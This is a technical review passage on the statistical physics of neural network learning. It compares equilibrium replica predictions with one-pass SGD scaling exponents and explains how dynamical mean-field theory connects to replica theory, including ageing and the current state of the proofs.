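One-pass training uses one example per step, so t = n. For β = 1 and a constant learning rate, the error then falls as 1/n. This curve is steeper than the equilibrium law n^(−½) for noisy labels because the run starts slowly. The learning rate has to be small enough for the weakest feature that the run is meant to learn, or the random part of the steps swamps that feature's slow growth. In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, η has to be proportional to that feature's v_i. In a run meant to learn 100 features, the tenth takes a tenth as long as the hundredth. With a learning rate chosen for only ten features, the tenth would be learned ten times sooner.

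If we choose η for each budget n, learning feature i takes of order i^(2β)d^(r−1) examples, times a power of the number of teacher units. The error at the end of the budget is then

ε ∝ n^(1/(2β) − 1),

the same exponent as in equilibrium.

However, this compares noisy labels in equilibrium with noiseless labels in one-pass training. If we set σ² = 0 in the equilibrium equations, the only noise left is the error ε itself, which shrinks as the student learns. The threshold condition becomes

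k_c^(−2β) n/d ∝ k_c^(1−2β),

so k_c grows in proportion to n/d and the error falls as n^(1−2β) while k_c is below k. For β = 1 that is 1/n instead of n^(−½). So with noiseless labels in both theories, the data allow a faster decay than Ren and colleagues prove for SGD. Their condition on the learning rate takes no advantage of the shrinking fitting error, which may explain the difference. With noisy labels in both, the exponents probably agree, since constant noise should lower the usable learning rate only by a constant factor.

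Features with a quadratic part are easier for algorithms to learn. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) proved the same two equilibrium laws for a fixed number of even features of this kind with noisy labels, and showed that a spectral method achieves them. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) studied one-pass training on noiseless quadratic units and found the same time exponent as Ren and colleagues, with only about d examples, up to powers of log d.

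When the teacher has no quadratic part, the best known algorithms can have a worse error exponent than the data allow. Defilippis and colleagues proved that message passing needs on the order of i^(4β)d examples to learn the i-th He₄ feature, which halves the error exponent. One-pass SGD has a better exponent but needs on the order of i^(2β)d³ examples or more. For β = 1, message passing therefore needs fewer examples for every feature with i well below d.

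| Method | Features | Label noise | Examples to learn feature i | Exponent of n in the error | For β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | no quadratic part | yes | i^(2β)d | 1/(2β) − 1 | −½ |
| Bayes-optimal, equations extended to σ² = 0 | no quadratic part | none | id | 1 − 2β | −1 |
| Spectral method | even, with quadratic part | yes | i^(2β)d | 1/(2β) − 1 | −½ |
| Message passing | He₄ | yes | i^(4β)d | (1/(2β) − 1)/2 | −¼ |
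| One-pass SGD, fixed η | He₄ | none | i^β d/η | 1/β − 2 | −1 |
| One-pass SGD, η chosen for n | He₄ | none | at least i^(2β)d³ | 1/(2β) − 1 | −½ |

All the exponents in the table apply while some features are still unlearned.

Ordinary loss minimisation on a fixed training set can also follow the Bayes-optimal law if the weight-decay penalty is set correctly. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, derived this for quadratic networks by using message-passing equations beyond the range where they have been proved. With too little weight decay, the student fits noise and its error peaks when n is of order d².

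### A statistical threshold and an escape time

Both theories predict that the student learns strong features first, but they give different reasons why it hasn't learned a weak one. In equilibrium, the data contain too little information about the feature, so the student needs more examples, and longer training or a better algorithm can't help. In one-pass training with very small steps, SGD effectively follows the population loss, which contains every feature from the start. The student lacks a weak feature only because the force towards it is proportional to v_i and the initial overlap is tiny, so longer training is enough to learn it.

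The steps are also sudden for different reasons. In equilibrium they are first-order transitions, like those in earlier sections. In one-pass training the overlap grows continuously, but nearly all of the change comes at the end.

The exponent is the same because, in both theories, the number of examples needed to learn feature i is proportional to 1/v_i². In equilibrium, v_i² is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. In one-pass training, one factor of 1/v_i comes from the slow growth and the other from the smaller learning rate that a weak feature requires.

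Training for longer on the same training set can distinguish the two causes experimentally. A feature that then appears needed only more training time, whereas one that appears only with more data was below a threshold. Either cause could explain the weak features that Adam missed. Nguyen and Barbier leave open whether Adam's threshold was too high or the training procedure, including its 10,000 epochs, was inadequate.

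## When long training reaches equilibrium, and what has been proved

In the linear network, DMFT and the replica calculation gave the same final error because gradient descent ends at the ridge solution, which the replica calculation also describes. With thermal noise and a general prior on the weights, there is no explicit solution, but the two theories still agree if the dynamics eventually stop depending on the student's starting weights. The correlation and response functions then depend only on the delay between two times and obey the fluctuation–dissipation relation, so the DMFT equations reduce to the replica-symmetric saddle-point equations.

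### How the time drops out

The replica calculation compares different students trained on the same data, while DMFT compares one student's weights at two times. Once the weights no longer depend on their initial values, two snapshots taken far apart in time are like two independent draws from the Gibbs distribution. The correlation function of the weights at long delays is therefore the overlap q between two students in the replica calculation. At zero delay it is q + v, where v is again the variance of a weight within the Gibbs distribution.

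Take the linear student with label noise of variance D, and replace the ridge penalty by an arbitrary prior density g for each weight. Langevin dynamics with the loss divided by D then samples the student's posterior at temperature 1. In DMFT, a representative weight w with teacher weight u obeys

dw/dt = −(α/D)(w − u) + (ln g)′(w) + ∫ M(t, t′)(w(t′) − u) dt′ + ξ(t) + thermal noise,

where M is the memory kernel and ξ is Gaussian noise with covariance N(t, t′). After a long time both kernels depend only on the delay τ, and the fluctuation–dissipation relation gives M(τ) = −N′(τ). The rest takes three steps:

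1. Split ξ into a constant ξ₀ with variance N(∞) and a fluctuating part with covariance N(τ) − N(∞). The constant part comes from the fixed training set, so it never averages out.
2. Integrate the memory term by parts. It becomes a force (N(0) − N(∞))(w − u) and a friction term, whose kernel is also N(τ) − N(∞).
3. Friction and fluctuating noise with the same kernel act as a heat bath at temperature 1. They bring w to the Gibbs distribution of the remaining forces without changing that distribution.

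What remains is

P(w) ∝ g(w) exp(−ω(w − u)²/2 + ξ₀w), with ω = α/D − N(0) + N(∞).

This is the posterior for a single weight after one noisy measurement u + ξ₀/ω, when the student believes that the measurement has noise variance 1/ω. The same steps applied to the residual of one training example give

1/ω = (D + v)/α, and variance of ξ₀/ω = (D + E)/α,

where E is the excess error of the posterior average. Both v and E follow from the single-weight problem, so the equations close, and they no longer contain time. If the prior is correct, v equals E. For a Gaussian prior of variance 1 we then recover 1/E = 1 + α/(D + E), the formula for the best ridge penalty. A prior with half the correct variance corresponds to doubling the penalty, and at α = 2 and D = 1 the equations give E = 0.46, as before.

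### A theorem for Bayesian linear regression

Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025) proved this reduction in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*. They assume that the correlation and response functions approach forms that depend only on the delay, relax exponentially and satisfy the fluctuation–dissipation relation. Under these assumptions, the joint distribution of student and teacher weights converges to the one given by the single-weight problem.

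To show that the assumption holds, they use a log-Sobolev inequality for the posterior. It requires that, for every smooth function f of the weights,

Ent(f²) ≤ C · average of |∇f|², with Ent(F) = ⟨F ln F⟩ − ⟨F⟩ ln⟨F⟩,

where the averages are over the posterior. The inequality controls how fast Langevin dynamics forgets. Relative entropy measures how far the distribution of students is from the posterior, and it decays at least as fast as exp(−4t/C). It starts at order d, so the relative entropy per weight falls below any given level in a time that depends on C but not on d. A posterior with two clusters separated by a barrier proportional to d would need a C that grows exponentially with d, and the guarantee would be useless.

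Fan and colleagues list three settings in which C stays bounded:

- The prior is strongly log-concave, meaning that ln g curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- The label noise is large, so the data change the prior only weakly.
- The sample ratio α is large.

Even if the prior g isn't log-concave, the posterior is log-concave when (√α − 1)² > cD, where c is the most that ln g curves upwards, because the training loss then curves enough in every direction to compensate. For c = D = 1, this requires more than four examples per weight. The paper's large-α condition is much stricter because it has to hold at every noise level.

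Under the log-Sobolev inequality, the correlation and response functions converge exponentially to their stationary forms. DMFT takes d to infinity before t, but convergence is fast enough that the order of the limits doesn't matter, so the long-time limit of DMFT gives the errors of the true posterior. The replica formula for ln Z then follows by integrating the error over the noise level, starting from infinite noise, where ln Z is easy to calculate. This integration requires the inequality to hold at all larger noise levels too.

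Earlier proofs of the replica formula for this model mostly assumed that the student uses the correct prior. The dynamical proof also covers a student with an incorrect prior. But it requires a smooth, strictly positive prior density, which excludes weights restricted to ±1, and a linear model, which excludes hidden units.

The sufficient conditions are probably much stronger than necessary. Fan and colleagues also let the student learn its prior during training, and ran simulations in which it had to learn the centres of two Gaussian bumps. They used sample ratios from 0.25 to 4, where their inequality may not hold. The replica-symmetric solution passed the de Almeida–Thouless test at every setting they checked, and they conjecture that it is correct there. The replica free energy, as a function of the two centres, had two minima, one at the true centres and one with the bumps roughly exchanged.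 The starting values determined which minimum the student reached, so the final state can depend on the starting values even in a replica-symmetric problem if the student adapts its prior.

The argument is simpler for plain gradient flow on a convex loss with a ridge penalty λ. The distance to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), again independently of d, so training converges to the student described by the zero-temperature replica calculation.

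### Ageing

On a rugged loss, Langevin dynamics may show what physicists call ageing: the longer the student has been training, the longer it takes to change noticeably. The correlation function between the student's states at two times then depends on both times, not only on the gap between them, however long training has run.

In the two-layer network with reused examples, the hidden unit trained on pure noise follows the equations of the spherical 3-spin model if we keep only the cubic part of its problem and add thermal noise of temperature T. *Theoretical perspective on the glass transition and amorphous materials* (2010) credits Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993) with the exact long-time solution for models of this kind. In the usual units, where the energies of two states with overlap q have covariance q³d/2, ageing sets in below T ≈ 0.612.

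The weights then relax in two stages. In a time of order 1, the correlation falls from 1 to a plateau q. It falls from q to zero only over a time that grows with the age of the system. The fast motion obeys the fluctuation–dissipation relation at temperature T, whereas the slow motion obeys it at a higher, effective temperature:

3q(1 − q)² = T², and T_eff = Tq/(1 − q).

At T = 0.5 this gives q ≈ 0.64 and T_eff ≈ 0.88. The first equation expresses marginality, meaning that the fast motion is at the edge of stability. Altieri, Biroli and Cammarota (2020), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory and Aging Dynamics*, showed how to obtain the effective temperature from this condition within DMFT.

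One step of replica symmetry breaking has the same structure, with overlap q inside a cluster and zero between clusters. It adds one parameter, the size m of a group of copies, which lies between 0 and 1 in the limit s → 0. If we set m = T/T_eff, the replica formula reproduces the energy of the ageing system. The equilibrium calculation instead chooses m by making the free energy stationary, which gives a lower energy. As T goes to zero, ageing ends at an energy of −1.155 per weight, while the lowest possible energy is −1.172. The same gap appears in the two-layer network, between correlations with the label noise of 0.667 and 0.677. This gap also explains why Sarao Mannelli and colleagues selected marginal minima in their replica estimate for phase retrieval.

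Ageing can occur even where the equilibrium state is replica symmetric. In the 3-spin model, replica symmetry breaks only below T ≈ 0.586. At T = 0.6, the symmetric calculation correctly gives an equilibrium energy of −0.833, but a system that starts from a random state ages at an energy of about −0.825. Training therefore may not reach the replica-symmetric solution even when that solution is stable.

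When replica symmetry breaks in infinitely many steps, the dynamics has infinitely many slow time scales, each with its own effective temperature. Altieri and colleagues derived the equation for a representative variable for this dynamics and recovered the stochastic equation that underlies the replica solution. The correspondence relies on the system eventually losing memory of every state it has visited, which apparently doesn't happen in mixed spin glasses.

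When a teacher generates the data, ageing can keep training from finding a good student. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, reviews inference problems in which gradient-based algorithms do worse than message passing, which does not have to descend a rugged landscape.

### Other ways to miss equilibrium

A student can also lose memory of its starting point without reaching the state that dominates the Gibbs distribution. In a metastable state with a barrier proportional to d, the correlation and response functions can settle into forms that depend only on the delay and satisfy the fluctuation–dissipation relation. DMFT takes d to infinity before the long-time limit, so the student never leaves this state. Its long-time limit then solves the replica-symmetric equations, but another solution has lower free energy. The unspecialised state of the soft committee machine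 is an example, and in practice it makes sampling slow near the transition. The theorem of Fan and colleagues allows for this, because it does not claim that the equations have only one solution. Passing the fluctuation–dissipation test therefore shows that the student is in equilibrium within some state, but not that this state is the dominant one.

Some algorithms have no Gibbs distribution to converge to. Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017), in *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, derived DMFT for a perceptron with random patterns and almost arbitrary noise and friction. Their dynamics has an equilibrium only if the covariance of the noise matches the friction kernel. To see what happens otherwise, give a single weight ordinary friction, a quadratic loss of curvature μ, and noise with covariance A·exp(−|τ|/τ₀). Its variance times μ, which would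 equal the temperature in equilibrium, is

Aτ₀/(1 + μτ₀).

For the linear network at α = 2, μ ranges from 0.17 to 5.8. Noise with τ₀ = 1 then gives the flattest direction a temperature almost six times that of the steepest, so no single temperature describes the student. Fan and Wang left open the long-time behaviour of SGD, whose noise also depends on the current weights.

Agoritsas and colleagues also consider training that starts from an equilibrium state at a different temperature. A static cavity calculation gives the starting distribution and DMFT describes the dynamics that follow, so one can combine the two theories even when the final state is out of equilibrium.

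Early stopping means deliberately ending training before equilibrium, as in the wide two-layer network trained on noisy labels. In the linear network at α = 2 and D = 1, the best time to stop is about a ninth of the relaxation time of the slowest direction.

### Dynamical replica theory

Before the exact equations for reused data were practical to solve, Coolen and Saad (1999), in *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I. General Theory*, tried to follow training using quantities that each depend on a single time. They studied a perceptron with a noiseless teacher and αd stored examples. They tracked the overlaps Q and R together with the joint distribution P(a, b) of student and teacher pre-activations on the training set. This distribution also determines the training error.

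For large d, the three quantities follow deterministic equations that are exact but not closed. The equations contain an average over pairs of different training examples, and this average depends on the full distribution of the weights. Coolen and Saad replaced that distribution with a uniform one over all weight vectors that have the current Q, R and P. They also assumed that the result is the same for almost every training set. The missing average then becomes an equilibrium-like quantity that can be calculated with the replica method at each moment of training. As α goes to infinity, P becomes Gaussian and the equations reduce to the one-pass equations.

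The uniform distribution gives the correct equations if the current values of Q, R and P determine their later values. It is also exact in equilibrium when the loss depends only on these quantities and training satisfies detailed balance, as Langevin dynamics does. In other cases it is usually an approximation, because two students with the same Q, R and P can have different histories.

The error is easy to see in a linear student. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, gradient flow multiplies the initial variance of the weights by e^(−2μt). Assuming a uniform distribution over students with the same Q, R and P instead gives a variance of the form 1/(a + bμ). At t = 1 and α = 2, the true variance is 55 times smaller at μ = 3 than at μ = 1, but the assumed form allows a ratio of at most 3.4. The two forms agree to first order in t at short times and, with thermal noise, agree again at long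 times, when the variance is T/μ. DMFT avoids this error by tracking the correlation and response at all pairs of times.

### The state of the proofs

Most of the replica formulas for a single unit are now theorems, including those of Barbier and colleagues for the Bayes-optimal error and of Aubin and colleagues for convex losses. Outside these cases replica symmetry can fail, and there are fewer results. Urbani notes that mathematicians have proved the full replica-symmetry-breaking solution for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Fan and colleagues mention a similar proof for estimating a rank-one matrix with the wrong prior, where the solution need not be replica symmetric. Barbier and colleagues' formula for networks as wide as their input is still a conjecture.

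The one-pass equations are well established when the number of hidden units is fixed and the number of examples is proportional to d. Fan and Wang's version, which they obtained as a limit of multi-pass SGD, also allows penalties other than ridge. With those penalties, the overlaps alone are not enough and one has to follow the distribution of a representative weight, but the dynamics still have no memory.

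For DMFT, Nishiyama and Imaizumi credit the proof for gradient flow to Celentano and co-workers (2021), and the proof for SGD with batches proportional to n to Gerbelot and co-workers (2024). The results for smaller batches, discussed with the two-layer network, build on the gradient-flow proof. That proof holds the gradient fixed during short time intervals, so that each interval is one step of an algorithm similar to AMP, for which state evolution has been proved. It takes d to infinity first and then shrinks the intervals. State evolution covers any fixed number of steps, so the theorem covers any fixed training time.

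| Proved result | Main conditions | Training time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Replica formula for the Bayes-optimal error | single unit, known prior and output rule | does not apply |
| Replica formula for the loss minimum | single unit, convex loss, ridge penalty | does not apply |
| Replica formula with a wrong prior | linear model, log-Sobolev inequality | does not apply |
| One-pass equations | fixed number of hidden units, smooth activation | fixed number of examples per weight |
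| DMFT for gradient flow and SGD | fixed number of hidden units, smooth loss | fixed number of passes |
| DMFT reaching equilibrium | linear model, Langevin noise, log-Sobolev inequality | unlimited |

The smoothness conditions exclude some standard examples. Fan and Wang require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the pre-activations and to have bounded first and second derivatives, including with respect to the teacher's pre-activation. Noiseless sign labels violate this because they are discontinuous, and phase retrieval with plain squares violates it because its gradient grows too fast. Their model also fixes the output weights, which Montanari and Urbani train. The results hold only up to a fixed training time, but a phase-retrieval student needs time of order log d to find the teacher's direction, which exceeds any fixed limit when d is large enough.

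### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Nearly every calculation in this field assumes Gaussian inputs, but several of the theorems hold under weaker assumptions. Fan and Wang assume only that the entries of an input are independent, with mean zero, equal variances and bounded higher moments. Nishiyama and Imaizumi, and Fan and colleagues, assume independent entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Inputs with random ±1 entries therefore lead to the same DMFT equations as Gaussian inputs.

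The reason is the central limit theorem. A pre-activation is a sum of d small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual entries. This fails if a few weights dominate the sum. Suppose the inputs are ±1 and the phase-retrieval teacher depends only on the first entry. Its pre-activation is then ±1 and its label is always 1, so you can't learn which entry it depends on from any amount of data. With Gaussian inputs, the same teacher would be learnable. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring the distribution of the teacher's weights to have a limit with finite moments.

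Independence is a strong restriction because it excludes data such as images, whose neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. Some results allow correlations, including the one-pass theorem of Collins-Woodfin and colleagues and the least-squares formulas. In a linear network, the input distribution affects the generalisation error of a given student only through its covariance. Its other properties can affect the error only by changing the student that training produces.

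For nonlinear networks and real images, the evidence comes from simulations. For example, Barbier and colleagues and Goldt and colleagues ran experiments with handwritten digits, and their results largely agreed with the Gaussian theory. However, both groups used a random teacher network to label the images. Real labels identify the digit in each image, and they can depend on features of the images that the covariance does not capture.
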